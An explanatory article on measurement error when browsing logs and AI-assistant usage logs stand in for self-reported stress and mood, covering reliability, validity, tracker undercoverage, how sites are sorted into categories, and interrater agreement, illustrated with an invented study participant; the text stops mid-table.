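# Browsing and usage logs as stand-ins for reported stress and mood: measurement error and the evaluation of AI assistants

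## What a log records and what a questionnaire asks

Software on a person's device keeps a browsing log, which records the web addresses, and sometimes the apps, that the person opens, with times. The provider of an AI assistant (a program such as ChatGPT that answers requests in ordinary language) keeps a usage log, which records sessions, messages and often the messages' text. Neither log measures stress, mood or loneliness. Researchers who want to know whether time online or with an assistant is associated with feeling worse must either also ask people how they feel or use the log as a stand-in for their answers.

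The example here is an invented study participant on a Tuesday evening. She has installed the study's tracker on her laptop, uses an AI assistant, and answers the study's questions.

| Record | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing log | Tue 21:04 | news.example/rents, 95 seconds |
| Browsing log | Tue 21:06 | shop.example/lamps, 140 seconds |
| Browsing log | Tue 21:09 | assistant.example/chat, 1,310 seconds |
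| Usage log | Tue 21:09 | Web session, 9 messages; the first reads "Make this email to my landlord sound less angry" |
| Usage log | Tue 23:52 | Phone session, 2 messages; the first reads "How long does it normally take to fall asleep?" |
| Momentary rating | Tue 21:40 | "I feel stressed": 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 |
| Perceived Stress Scale | Sun 11:15 | Ten answers about the past month, total 22 out of 40 |

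The last row comes from a widely used questionnaire. *A Global Measure of Perceived Stress* (Cohen, Kamarck and Mermelstein, 1983) introduced it with fourteen questions about how unpredictable, uncontrollable and overloading people find their lives. Carnegie Mellon University's *Perceived Stress Scale (PSS)* describes a shorter version with ten questions, including "In the last month, how often have you felt nervous and 'stressed'?" Answers run from 0 (never) to 4 (very often). Four questions are about positive experiences, such as feeling on top of things, so the scorer reverses those answers before adding up all ten.

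A total score of 22 does not correspond to a fixed level of stress. *PSS*, an FAQ page from Cohen's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, gives no cut-offs for high or low stress, because the scale is not a diagnostic instrument and supports only comparisons between people in the same sample. Studies often sort people into low, moderate and high bands anyway.

Momentary ratings come from ecological momentary assessment, a method in which people answer a few short questions several times a day, wherever they are. Rohde, Homan and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood*, prompted 93 Swiss students ten times a day for a week to rate statements like "I feel stressed" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Some questions classed as ecological momentary assessment cover a longer period. In another Swiss study, *How ambient temperature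 affects mood*, people answered "How do you feel today?" four times a day. The period this question covers grows from an hour or two of waking life at nine in the morning to a whole day at nine in the evening.

### Construct, proxy, reliability, validity

Suppose a researcher wants to know how long people sleep. Sleep duration is the construct, the thing she wants to measure. She cannot watch each person sleep, so she records the longest stretch of the night during which their phone screen stays off. That stretch is a proxy, something she records in place of the construct because it is easier to get.

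Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that is not random error. Suppose the dark stretches of a hundred people have a variance of 4 squared hours, of which 1 comes from accidents of a particular night, such as a late call or a flat battery. The reliability is then 3/4, or 0.75. If a researcher averages seven nights, and the accidents are independent from night to night, the error variance falls to 1/7 and the reliability rises to 3/(3 + 1/7), about 0.95.

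Validity is the degree to which the dark stretch measures sleep and not something else. Averaging over more nights does not improve it. If a man lies awake in the dark for two hours every night, his dark stretch is highly reliable but overstates his sleep by two hours each time. Large logs can be very reliable, which makes it easy to forget to check their validity.

The same two tests apply to questionnaires. One estimate of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, is based on how well the items of a scale agree with each other. Cohen and colleagues found alphas of 0.84 to 0.86 for the fourteen-item version, and the university's page gives 0.78 for the ten-item one. Another estimate is the correlation between the same people's scores at two different times (0 means no linear relation, 1 a perfect one). It was 0.85 for 82 students who answered again after two days, but only 0.55 for 64 people in a stop-smoking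 programme who answered again after six weeks. Cohen and colleagues expected a drop, since stress changes over six weeks. But the groups differed in more than the interval, and stress may vary more than usual while people are quitting smoking.

With a single momentary item, a researcher can't tell whether a jump from 3 to 5 is a real change or a slip of the thumb. A second item lets the researcher at least estimate the error. *Emotion regulation variability and flexibility in daily life* reports a reliability of 0.98 for differences between people on a two-item mood slider, and 0.86 for one person's changes from moment to moment.

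Validity is harder to establish because no device can measure how stressed someone feels, whereas a sleep laboratory could check the phone against electrodes. Psychologists therefore judge validity indirectly, by testing whether scores correlate with the things they should correlate with. *Music mindfulness acutely modulates autonomic activity and improves psychological state*, an intervention study that used part of the scale, cites a sample of 2,387 American adults in which ten-item scores had a respectable but far from perfect correlation of 0.39 with the stress people reported for an average week.

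Two questionnaires can also correlate so strongly that they may measure much the same thing. In the two student samples of 1983, perceived stress correlated 0.76 and 0.65 with a scale of depressive symptoms. When Cohen and colleagues controlled for depressive symptoms, perceived stress still correlated with physical symptoms, but the correlations fell from 0.52 and 0.65 to 0.16 and 0.17, and the second was no longer statistically significant. The scale captures something besides depression, but in these samples it did little to help predict physical complaints.

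### Why researchers ask, and what is wrong with the answers

Until the 1980s, researchers usually measured stress by adding up life events on a checklist, such as a bereavement or a lost job. Like a usage log, this counted events without measuring how stressful people found them. Cohen and colleagues objected that an event harms a person only if that person finds it threatening and lacks the means to cope. In their three samples, the number of events correlated only 0.17 to 0.39 with perceived stress, and perceived stress was the better predictor of physical symptoms in each.

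Part of that advantage may be an artefact, because the symptom scores also came from a questionnaire, and someone inclined to complain will complain on both. Visits to the student health centre are a fairer test because the researchers took them from clinic records. The correlations with visits were small, but they were higher for perceived stress than for life events. Perceived stress correlated 0.20 with visits over the following weeks in one sample and a non-significant 0.12 in the other, while the correlations for life events lay between −0.04 and 0.03.

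Self-report is the usual reference for felt states because only the person feeling them has access to them. It is still a poor reference. Stone, Schneider and Smyth (2022), in *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, divide answering into four steps: understanding the question, retrieving the information, summarising it and picking a response. Asking about the present moment mostly eases the second step.

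Respondents misunderstand questions more often than one might think. When interviewers asked people how often they had been angry over the past year, they took "angry" to mean rare, intense episodes, but when the question covered the past week, they took it to include minor irritations. Stone and colleagues also describe an experiment in which interviewers phoned people at random times and asked which period they had in mind when rating their current state. After minimal training, 68% had used the moment before the call, and after fuller training, 98% had.

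Recalling and summarizing a period also introduces bias. People remember pain over a period as worse than the average of their ratings at the time, and the worst and last moments weigh heavily. Stone and colleagues cite evidence of this for pain, fatigue and negative mood within a single day. If monthly stress works the same way, which is an extrapolation, the invented woman's 22 depends partly on how she felt on Sunday morning.

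A respondent has to choose between "sometimes" and "fairly often", and people do not share a scale for that. In one laboratory study, groups that received stronger painful pressure gave the same average ratings as groups that received milder pressure, apparently because each person rated every stimulus against the range they had felt so far. Nobody knows whether people rate their everyday moods this way. If they do, a person whose whole year had got worse could go on giving the same answers.

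Stone and colleagues collect estimates that about 7 to 15% of respondents in internet surveys barely read the questions. Other respondents skip them. The students in the study by Rohde and colleagues completed 54% of the scheduled prompts. It is hard to find out whether they skipped prompts at stressful moments, because there are no ratings for the prompts they missed.

The two instruments also agree only weakly, with students' average "stressed" ratings from the first day correlating 0.23 with their scores on the Perceived Stress Scale. A low figure is unsurprising, because one day is a small part of the month the scale covers, and the study admitted only students who scored at least 13, which narrows the range and tends to shrink correlations. With 93 people, the confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.41, which is wider than the one Rohde and colleagues print. Even so, a log that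 tracked one of these measures well could track the other badly. The choice between them depends on what the study means by stress. Stone and colleagues do not treat either kind as the gold standard, and they point out that remembered pain predicts some later behaviour better than the average of momentary ratings does.

### Two claims about logs

People who favour logs over questionnaires often claim both that logs measure behaviour better than memory does and that logged behaviour reveals how a person feels.

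There is a good deal of evidence that people's reports of their media use differ from the logs. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled 66 comparisons of self-reported and logged media use in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* and found an average correlation of 0.38. The average self-report came within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues (2026) obtained the data files that TikTok holds on 103 users for *Self-Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*. Among those who said they had used the app "sometimes" in the past month, one had received 99 videos and another 19,526. These results show only that self-reports and logs disagree. Trusting the log over the self-report takes a further argument, which is usually easy to make for behaviour.

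None of this bears on the second claim. The woman's tracker may have timed her 1,310 seconds with the assistant perfectly, but she may have been worried, bored or pleased with her email during that time. Bosch and Revilla (2022) make a similar distinction in *When survey science met web tracking*, an error framework for tracked data. They say such data are free from recall error, but expect fewer benefits for concepts that are not behaviours, such as attitudes. Still, the first claim is easily mistaken for the second. In *Examining the Association Between Internet Use and Perceived Stress in Adults*, a German tracking study, Belal, Luong and colleagues (2026) say in a single sentence that they will move beyond subjective self-reports and identify "digital markers of stress", but their stress scores come from the Perceived Stress Scale, a self-report questionnaire.

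A more direct record of behaviour is not always a better guide to mood. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared screen time recorded by a phone tracker with the screen time that 495 adolescents reported. The tracker's figures did not correlate with internalizing symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood. Only the adolescents' own estimates for the past year did, and weakly. Unhappy adolescents may remember their screen time differently, or a year's recollection may cover something that a shorter period of tracking misses.

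To support the second claim, researchers would need to compare logs with reported states in the same people over the same period. Webb, Hilt and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change*, write that a momentary questionnaire used in a trial should be reliable, related to existing measures without duplicating them, sensitive to change, and tied to clinically meaningful improvement. A log-based measure of stress should meet at least the same criteria.

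### From a state to an estimated effect

Several steps separate the woman's stress from a published result. She is tense (the state), so she opens the assistant to soften an email (the behaviour). The tracker stores an address, a time and a duration (the recorded event). An analyst has listed the address under "productivity" (the category). A script adds up the time spent on such visits over thirty days, say 11.4 hours (the number). A statistical model then relates those hours to stress scores across many people and months (the estimated effect).

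Only the first step is psychological, and it is the least reliable, because some tense people would go for a walk instead and a calm person might open the same page for work. The later steps are technical but still involve judgement. TikTok's files, for instance, record when videos arrived but not sessions, so Griffiths and colleagues had to define a session themselves, and they chose to end one after a gap of five minutes. They got similar results with gaps of ten and fifteen minutes, but researchers never check many such choices in this way.

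It is also unclear whether stress and mood change behaviour or behaviour changes them. Detecting stress from a log relies on the first effect, while evaluating whether an assistant harms or helps its users requires measuring the second. Both can happen in the same evening, and a correlation between hours of use and questionnaire scores is consistent with either.

An assistant can enter this chain in three forms. In a browsing log it is an address with a duration, which shows 22 minutes of use after the lamps but not whether the user was writing to a landlord or confessing something. In a usage log it is a set of counts: two sessions, eleven messages, one of the sessions close to midnight. Those counts include use on the phone, where the study had no tracker, but leave out the news, the shop and any rival assistant. The third form is the text of the conversation, which is much richer because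 people sometimes write down how they feel, but it is still not an answer to a question about feelings. The woman typed her first message to get an email fixed, and a human or machine reader has to guess whether "less angry" describes her, her draft or only how her landlord is likely to read it.

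## Which activity a tracker captures and which it misses

The invented participant typed her question about falling asleep on her phone, but the study's tracker was on her laptop, so the question is missing from her browsing log. This is called undercoverage, which means that a log misses activity on an untracked device, browser or app. Undercoverage affects more than half of the participants in the panels that Bosch and Revilla review.

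### Four kinds of tracker

Bosch and Revilla group trackers into four kinds. The table draws on their framework and on their earlier slides, *When survey science met online tracking* (2021).

| Tracker | How it works | Where it runs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | Records continuously on the device | Computers and Android devices, but not iPhones or iPads | What people do inside other apps |
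| Continuous plug-in | Records pages as one browser loads them | Computers | Other browsers, phones, programs outside the browser |
| History export | Copies the browser's stored history once | Computers | Everything after the export, and whatever the person had deleted |
| Proxy | Sends a device's traffic on one network, such as the home wifi, through the researchers' server | Any device | Traffic over other networks |

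Most projects combine several tracking tools but often still miss some activity. *Measuring Citizen's Digital Behaviours Using Web Trackers and Data Donations* (Bosch) gives the example of a person who reads online news for 23 minutes across a phone, a laptop and a tablet. With one app and one browser plug-in installed, the log shows 11 minutes.

Proxies also log the data a phone exchanges with the internet all day without anyone touching it, so an algorithm has to identify which traffic came from the person, and it sometimes gets this wrong. The panel that Bosch and Revilla studied used proxies for iPhones and iPads because Apple's terms did not allow tracking apps. In Italy and Spain, the gap between reported and logged time online was almost an hour larger for participants with these devices than for the others. In Portugal there was no significant difference.

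As of 2022, Bosch and Revilla knew of no tracker that could record what happens inside an app. A log may show that someone opened the Twitter app at ten o'clock, but not whose posts she read. Depending on the country, the trackers also could not record private browsing windows for 6 to 14% of participants, and for 12 to 21% they recorded only the domain (such as theguardian.com) and not the page.

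Researchers also need a rule for how long a recorded visit lasted. *The dynamics of political and affective polarisation* (Torcal, Carty and colleagues, 2023) describes the rule used in a five-country study of political attitudes, the same project that Bosch and Revilla used as their test case. The tracker timed each visit from when a page appeared on the screen until the person switched to another page, and it did not count pages in background tabs. Under that rule, the woman's 1,310 seconds with the assistant could include ten minutes she spent away from the screen making tea.

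### Errors in who is in the data and in what the data measure

Bosch and Revilla adapted their framework from one that survey researchers use for questionnaires. It covers both representation, which is how well the people in the data match the population, and measurement, which is how well the numbers reflect what the researcher wanted to know.

There are four types of representation error. Coverage error occurs when people cannot take part even if they are willing, such as a man who goes online only with a device that no tracker supports. Sampling error occurs because a different random draw of participants might include fewer night owls and produce a different average. Missing data error can occur because people who refuse the tracker may visit different sites from those who accept it. Adjustment error can occur when an analyst gives extra weight to the few pensioners in the sample to match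 the census, because pensioners who install trackers are probably keener on the internet than most pensioners.

The measurement side has three kinds of error. Specification error occurs when the definition of a measure does not fit the concept. Bosch and Revilla give the example of a study of the 2016 American election that set out to measure people's total consumption of fake news but tracked only their computers. Measurement error occurs when the definition is sound but the record is wrong, as when a participant's father reads the news on her laptop and the log records his reading as hers. In a Spanish panel, participants shared more than 60% of their desktop computers and 40% of their laptops and tablets to some degree, but only 9% of their smartphones. Processing error occurs after collection. If a company shortens every web address to its domain before handing over the data, a measure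 of sports reading will miss the time people spent on a newspaper's sports pages.

If a log shows no visits to Facebook for two weeks, the person may have stayed away or may have used an untracked phone, and the log can't distinguish the two. Torcal and colleagues therefore asked people whose devices were not all tracked whether they had visited Facebook on another device. In autumn 2021, about 10 to 11% of tracked participants in each of the five countries had a false zero, meaning that they had used Facebook but the log showed no visits. By the following spring the figure was between 23 and 40%, although the share of people with an untracked device had barely changed. For Twitter, the share of false zeros rose in three countries and fell in two. Whatever caused the increase for Facebook, a researcher who treated these zeros as real could have concluded that many people gave up Facebook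 over the winter. Studies of how a person's mood varies with her own use depend on this kind of comparison over time.

### How much goes missing

Bosch, Sturgis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering digital trace data biases*, measured undercoverage in commercial panels in Spain, Portugal and Italy. Panel members have already agreed to tracking and have a tracker on at least one device. The researchers combined a survey, in which participants listed the devices they use to go online, with the panel company's records of which devices carry a tracker.

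More than 70% of participants had at least one untracked device. According to Bosch's slides on the study, the trackers covered everyone with a single device, which follows from the panel's entry rule. They fully covered 34% of those with two devices, 13% of those with three, 1% of those with four and nobody with five or more. Coverage was 52% for Android phones and tablets but 10% for Apple's. These figures leave out untracked browsers on tracked devices. When Bosch and Revilla counted those, the share of participants with at least one untracked device or browser rose to between 80 and 86%.

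The number and type of devices predicted undercoverage better than people's characteristics and attitudes did. This is mildly reassuring for research on stress, because it suggests that the gaps come mostly from hardware rather than temperament. But undercoverage could still be related to stress, because owning a Mac or a fourth device depends partly on having money, and lack of money is stressful.

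To see how these gaps affect results, the researchers ran simulations. They took the people whose devices were all tracked, treated their logs as the truth, deleted the computer or phone records of some of them, and recalculated the results. In a scenario that Bosch calls realistic, average time online fell from 221 to 157 minutes, a loss of 29%, and the proportion of people who seemed to avoid news altogether rose from 17% to 31%. In an earlier simulation, Bosch and Revilla found a loss of around 14%, but they counted only people with all their computers or all their mobile devices untracked, and they expected the real figure to be higher.

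Bosch and colleagues also found substantial bias in multivariate estimates, which relate browsing to several other variables at once. According to Bosch and Revilla, undercoverage typically reduces predictive power. This happens because undercoverage varies between people. If every log missed a third of the person's activity, averages would be too low, but correlations with stress would stay the same. In practice, one participant's log may be complete while another's omits her phone, so ranking them by logged time can put them in the wrong order. A study that finds no association between hours online and mood may therefore have missed one.

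The size of these effects is less certain than their existence. People with complete coverage mostly own one or two devices, so their logs may be a poor model for someone who owns four. The Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, where Bosch works, also cautions in its summary of the study that the simulations may not capture every real-world complexity. The Centre recommends stressing the academic purpose and benefits of the research to persuade participants to install trackers on all their devices and browsers. Researchers can also use survey answers to find and correct gaps in the logs, and adjust for missing data by weighting participants or estimating the missing values.

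Some evidence from outside the simulations also suggests that trackers miss activity. In Pew Research Center's *The promise and pitfalls of using passive data to measure online news* (2020), 13% of tracked American adults visited the Fox News website or app in one month. The measurement company Comscore, which combines a tracked panel with counting code on publishers' own pages, put the figure at 41% of online adults for roughly the same period. The two methods differ in other ways, but a threefold gap is hard to explain without a good deal of missing activity.

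### Who agrees to be tracked, and whether they behave differently

The company Netquest invited people in nine countries to install a tracker, and between 28% (in the United States) and 53% (in Colombia) accepted, according to Bosch and Revilla. Gilsbach, Piepenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Participation in Web Tracking Studies Through Monetary Incentives*, invited 1,862 members of a German research panel to install a browser plug-in for 60 days. Of these, 52% consented, but only about half of those who consented installed it, which left 490 people, or 26% of those invited. The median participant had 36 days with any recorded browsing. The people invited had all already joined a panel and used a suitable browser on a computer, so a smaller share of the general population would install the plug-in.

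The team also randomly varied the payments. Five euros that people could keep whether or not they consented raised consent from 48 to 57%, but had no significant effect on later steps. Offering a payment for staying active for at least 30 days had no effect on consent, but it raised the share of consenting people who installed the plug-in from 42 to 54%, mainly because of the highest offer of 40 euros. It also increased the average number of tracked days from 28 to 36.

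People with better computer skills were more likely to install the plug-in and had more tracked days. Worry about privacy predicted none of the three outcomes, which is surprising because researchers often blame it for refusals. The models included no measure of stress or mood, so they cannot show whether people under strain drop out more often. It seems plausible that someone having a bad month would put off installing research software, which would leave the study with too few people under strain.

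Participants can also hide some of their browsing, and researchers often exclude some themselves. The plug-in in *Tracing Knowledge Gaps*, a study of education and news knowledge, skipped sites for banking, insurance, email and explicit content, and participants could pause it for fifteen minutes at a time. The German plug-in had a private mode. These protections are sensible and probably necessary for consent, but a tracker that skips banking sites will miss a woman checking her account because she is worried about her overdraft.

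It is less clear whether people browse differently because they know that someone will study the log. No experiment had tested this when Bosch and Revilla wrote their framework, and the one quasi-experiment they cite, on smartphone tracking, suggested that people may not change their behaviour. *Exposed* (2025), a study of how visible people's browsing is to outside companies, lists the problem as a limitation and therefore treats its estimates as lower bounds, but it assumes the effect rather than measuring it.

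A direct test of whether tracking changes behaviour would compare tracked with untracked behaviour, but *Improving the quality of individual-level online information tracking* (2024) notes that nobody can observe untracked behaviour. A history export partly solves this problem because it includes days from before the person had heard of the study. An assistant's usage log would also help, since the provider keeps it whether or not the user joins a study. Researchers could check whether people's use of the assistant changes in the week they sign up for a study.

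People may react more strongly to being tracked when they use assistants than when they read news sites. The German plug-in stored page content as well as addresses. Such a plug-in could in principle store a conversation with an assistant, unless the researchers exclude the site, and people may not want to describe a panic attack while it is running.

### Which uses of an assistant leave an address

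*What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025) is a Pew Research Center study of the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. The participants came from a panel whose members install a tracking app on at least one device. Pew started with 1,254 people who had answered a survey in 2023, but by March 2025 some had left the panel, some did not agree to share their individual data, and some recorded no activity that month. The remaining 900 made about 2.5 million page visits.

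In that month, 13% of participants visited the website of a chatbot or another generative AI tool, and 20% of those under 30 visited a chatbot's site. In a Pew survey from August 2024, one third of adults said they had ever used a chatbot. The survey figure covers any past use, and many people who have tried a chatbot once will not have used one in a given month, so the difference can't be attributed to phone apps alone.

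Chapekis and colleagues report that their tracker required participants to install a VPN, a program that routes a device's traffic through another server, on their personal devices. The data may therefore miss activity on work computers and any other device that participants did not register. The data also cover only web browsers, not other applications.

The following account of which kinds of assistant use trackers capture and miss is inferred from these limits and those of trackers in general, not from a test.

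| Use of the assistant | What a browsing log would contain |
|---|---|
| Website on a tracked computer | The assistant's address and a duration |
| App on a tracked phone | At most the app's name and a duration, and nothing if the study collects only browser data |
| Separate program on a computer | Usually nothing |
| Any form on a work device | Nothing, if the employer does not allow trackers |
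| Spoken requests to a smart speaker | Nothing, though a proxy on the home network might register traffic |
| AI summary above search results | The address of an ordinary search |
| Assistant inside email or document software | The address of the mailbox or document, if it is open in a browser |

Phone apps are the easiest of these gaps to narrow, because an app-based tracker can at least record how long they are used on Android. In the study by Torcal and colleagues, the trackers recorded apps on mobile devices but only web addresses on computers. They would have logged an assistant's phone app and missed its desktop program, so a person who switched between them would have seemed to change how much she used the assistant.

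Pew's 2020 study pointed out that employees may not be allowed to install tracking software on their employer's computers or phones, so a tracker can miss what they do at work. This gap matters more for assistants than for many other sites, because people use assistants to write reports and answer colleagues. A log from personal devices could miss a whole working day of requests and record only ten minutes of conversation in the evening, which would make the person's use look lighter and less work-related than it is.

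Assistants inside other products raise a different problem because the log records an address that does not reveal the assistant. In Pew's data, 58% of participants made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. The researchers could not tell this from the addresses, so they retrieved the results pages again through an outside service in April, and the summaries they counted may differ from what participants saw in March. The data also cannot show whether anyone read a summary. Chapekis and colleagues did not try to retrieve pages from email and calendar tools that require a login, since the content would almost certainly have differed from what the participant saw.

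Of the same 900 people in the same month, therefore, 13% used AI if that means visiting a tool's own site, and 58% did if it includes search summaries. Both definitions are valid, but researchers studying wellbeing have to choose between them, because confiding in a chatbot and glancing at a summary of opening hours are unlikely to have the same relation to loneliness.

The narrow definition also leaves little data to analyse. Thirteen per cent of 900 people is roughly 120. Pages that were mainly about AI, including the chatbots' own sites, made up fewer than 0.05% of all visits, or at most about 1,200 in the month. These figures are from March 2025 and are probably higher now. Still, a study of how visits to an assistant's website relate to changes in mood needs far more participants than its millions of logged pages might suggest, or participants who use assistants a lot.

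A provider's usage log fills many of these gaps, because it covers one account on every device. But it misses rival assistants and any use without an account, and it records two people who share an account as one. Researchers who have only a browsing log could ask participants whether they also used an assistant on a device or in an app that the tracker did not cover, as Torcal and colleagues did for Facebook. They would need to repeat the question during the study, because people change devices and may do so for reasons related to how they feel, like the woman in the example who switched from her laptop to her phone because she could not sleep.

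## How web addresses are sorted into categories, and what the sorting gets wrong

Even a tracker that missed nothing would record only addresses. Researchers have ideas about how news, shopping or games might relate to stress, so someone has to sort the addresses by activity. Misclassification means putting a site, visit or conversation in the wrong category. More work would prevent some of it, but some is unavoidable as long as the log holds only addresses.

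### One sorting procedure from start to finish

Belal and colleagues used seven months of logs from German panel members, covering 47 million visits to 236,955 domains and 13.6 million visits to 13,476 apps. They combined categories from app stores and commercial website classification services, and analysed eight: entertainment, social media, messaging, news, adult content, games, shopping and productivity. They labelled the subdomains of large platforms separately, so google.com counted as search and mail.google.com as productivity.

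Two of the researchers then independently categorized the domains and apps that made up about 85% of all visits (84% on computers and 85% on mobile devices), and settled any disagreements together. They labeled 3,777 domains and 989 apps, which were under 2% of all the domains and about 7% of all the apps.

Finally, the researchers kept a participant in the analysis only if they could use the list to label at least 80% of her visits. Two other filters removed the fifth of participants with the least time online and anyone who spent more than a quarter of that time on survey sites. In the first month, the three filters cut the computer users from 981 to 359 and the mobile users from 907 to 519. The paper gives no separate figure for the 80% rule. If the filter for light users removed a fifth of each group, the other two removed about another 43% of the computer users and 23% of the mobile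 users, so the 80% rule may have excluded many people.

Researchers can also buy category labels instead of assigning them by hand. *Mis-shapes, Mistakes, Misfits* (Vallina, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2020) compared 13 commercial classification services on 4.4 million hostnames and described their methods as often opaque. Labelling by hand is slow, but other researchers can check the list and dispute its labels.

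### What a kappa of 0.7 says about the labels

Belal and colleagues checked their labels by comparing the two researchers' choices on 200 randomly chosen domains, and they report a Cohen's kappa of 0.7. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* gives the general formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

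In Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is how often the two raters would match if each assigned labels at random, in the proportions that rater actually used. If chance agreement is 20%, a kappa of 0.7 means that they agreed on 76% of the 200 domains and disagreed on 48, because (0.76 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.7. The 20% is a guess, but the result changes little with 10% (54 disagreements) or 30% (42).

If every domain has one right label, at least one researcher was wrong about each of the 48 disputed domains, so at least 48 of the 400 labels, or 12%, were wrong before any discussion. Kappa does not set an upper limit on the error, because it counts shared mistakes as agreement. If both researchers take a gossip site for a newspaper, kappa goes up. The discussion probably corrected many of the disputed labels, but it could not correct mistakes that both researchers had made.

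Belal and colleagues call their agreement substantial, the usual term for a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently observers classify broken shoulders, uses the same bands and describes them as arbitrary.

Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters judged 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, yet kappa was 0.027. Nearly all the answers were the same, so chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement. A kappa from a study with eight evenly used categories is therefore hard to compare with one from a study where most sites fall into a single category.

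### Why one popular site can matter more than 300,000 others

The 200 domains in the check counted equally, although people spend far more time on some sites than on others. If the researchers drew them from the 3,777 labelled domains, each had about a one in nineteen chance of being included. The check could easily have missed the few heavily used sites where an error would distort the results most.

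*How Americans Spend Their Time Online* (Lazer, Ozturan and colleagues, 2026) found that ten platforms accounted for 49% of browsing time on computers, and Gmail alone for 16.4%. According to Northeastern University's *Gmail first, everything else later* (2026), the average participant spent more time on Gmail than on the bottom 300,000 of the 344,753 sites combined. Mislabelling Gmail would therefore put more browsing time in the wrong category than mislabelling all 300,000 of those sites.

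Errors on small sites also tend to go in different directions, while putting Gmail in the wrong category skews the results for nearly everyone in the same direction, and for some people much more than others. In the study by Lazer and colleagues, people over 65 spent 36.7% of their time on email, compared with 11% for people under 30. If German habits are similar, a scheme that counts email as productivity will rank a retired woman who writes to her grandchildren all morning among the most productive people in the sample. Belal and colleagues adjusted for age, which should remove part of this problem, but the scheme can still treat a difference in how much two 70-year-old women write to their families as a difference in productivity.

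A language model can label many more domains than two people can. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses Comscore data on home-computer browsing in more than 200,000 American households. The researchers sorted the 160,000 most visited domains by purpose. A program first collected the description that each site's owner put in the page's code. A language model then listed five main activities for the site and, in a further step, labelled it as productive, leisure or advertising infrastructure, and as either single-use or mixed-use. Productive uses included education, job search, health care and shopping, and leisure included games, films and social activities.

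Two authors labelled the 70 domains with the most page views by hand and adjusted the instructions until the model's answers substantially agreed with theirs. These were the right domains to check, since errors there affect the most page views. But because the instructions were tuned on the same 70 domains, the agreement is only weak evidence of how well the model did on the other 159,930.

The model labelled google.com productive, and that one label covered 13.7% of all browsing time in 2021. UCLA Anderson Review, a business-school magazine, points out that the label applies even when someone is searching for cat videos. It probably covers time on Gmail too, since Gmail has no separate entry among the largest domains, even though the paper says email providers should count as mixed-use.

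### Wrong labels, sites with many uses, and the part without labels

Some labels are plain mistakes that a more careful annotator could fix. The model in the Comscore study described playtika.com as a gaming company and then labelled it mixed-use, although games count as leisure in that scheme. In the German study, two dating sites are in different categories, with fdating.com under messaging and romeo.com under adult content. Either category is defensible, but the two sites should share one, because otherwise the same activity is counted differently on each. Wunderweib.de, a women's lifestyle magazine, is under news. Each wrong label distorts the totals for two categories, because it takes hours from one and adds them to the other.

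A site's label can be correct and still not show what people read there. Bild.de is a newspaper's site, so "news" is correct, but its readers may be there for politics, football or celebrity divorces. Belal and colleagues say that their news category mixes political, sports and entertainment sources, and that future work should separate them. Blank and colleagues have the same difficulty when they estimate how much of a site's activity ChatGPT could take over. They cannot divide the time on a site between its five activities, so they treat all five as happening at once.

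Unlabelled visits are a different problem because their share varies from person to person. The average was about 15%, but it will be higher for someone who spends her evenings on a tinnitus forum and the websites of a local choir and a small debt-advice charity. The 80% rule excludes a person with 79% of her visits labelled but keeps one with 81%, even though almost a fifth of that person's visits are not counted in any category. The rule also counts visits, whereas the statistical models use hours, so a person could meet the threshold even if a few very long visits to an unlabelled site made up much of her browsing time.

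Dropping people with unusual browsing makes the remaining data cleaner and the sample more conventional. But it would bias the results if people visit more obscure sites when they are worried, which seems plausible for illness and debt. Belal and colleagues had stress scores for the people they dropped, so comparing those scores with the scores of people who stayed could test this. The paper describes the remaining sample only by age, gender and income.

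### What the text on the page adds

Researchers have to look at what was on the screen to find out how much a correct label leaves out. Muise, Ram and colleagues (2023) did this in *Identification, Impacts, and Opportunities of Three Common Measurement Considerations* for 115 Americans, whose phones took a screenshot every five seconds for two weeks. A program extracted the text from 4.9 million screenshots, and a classifier trained on about 125,000 hand-labelled ones flagged those that contained politics. Its F score was 0.78 out of a possible 1. This score combines the share of flagged screenshots that were political with the share of political screenshots that the classifier flagged.

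The average participant spent 1.13% of screen time in news apps and 1.68% on political content, but only 0.15% on political content in news apps. About 9% of the political content people saw came through news apps, and more than three quarters of their time in those apps went to sport, gossip, weather and similar topics. Muise and colleagues use the term "entangling" for the mistake of treating a format, such as a news app, as a measure of content.

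Like undercoverage, the mismatch varies from person to person, so correcting for the average would not fix it. Time in news apps and time on politics correlated at only 0.37 across participants. The heaviest user of news apps saw very little politics, and the person with the largest share of political content got none of it from a news app.

The note also describes two mistakes in counting. "Flattening" means counting visits equally, regardless of length. Almost half of the stretches of political content lasted five seconds, the shortest the method could detect, and the longest lasted nearly thirty minutes. "Bundling" means adding up total time, regardless of how it was divided. Stretches of ten seconds or less made up 17% of the total political time, and Muise and colleagues cite an experiment in which fewer than 20% of people remembered an advertisement after ten seconds, while 97% recognised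 its content after four minutes. Researchers studying stress can make both mistakes. Thirty ten-second glances at the headlines take as long as reading one five-minute article, but they are unlikely to feel the same, and a count of visits would give the glances thirty times as much weight.

The sample is small, and Muise and colleagues warn against generalising their specific figures. Muise also heads a company that collects this kind of data, although the note says that he did the research before and independently of it. Data from browsers point the same way, though. *Improving the quality of individual-level online information tracking* describes WebTrack, a browser plug-in that stores the content of pages as people view them. In spring 2020, 1,185 people in Germany and Switzerland used it and produced about 2.1 million visits. The researchers measured exposure to politics in three ways:

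| Method | Share of all visits |
|---|---|
| Every visit to a domain on a list of news sites | 8.39% |
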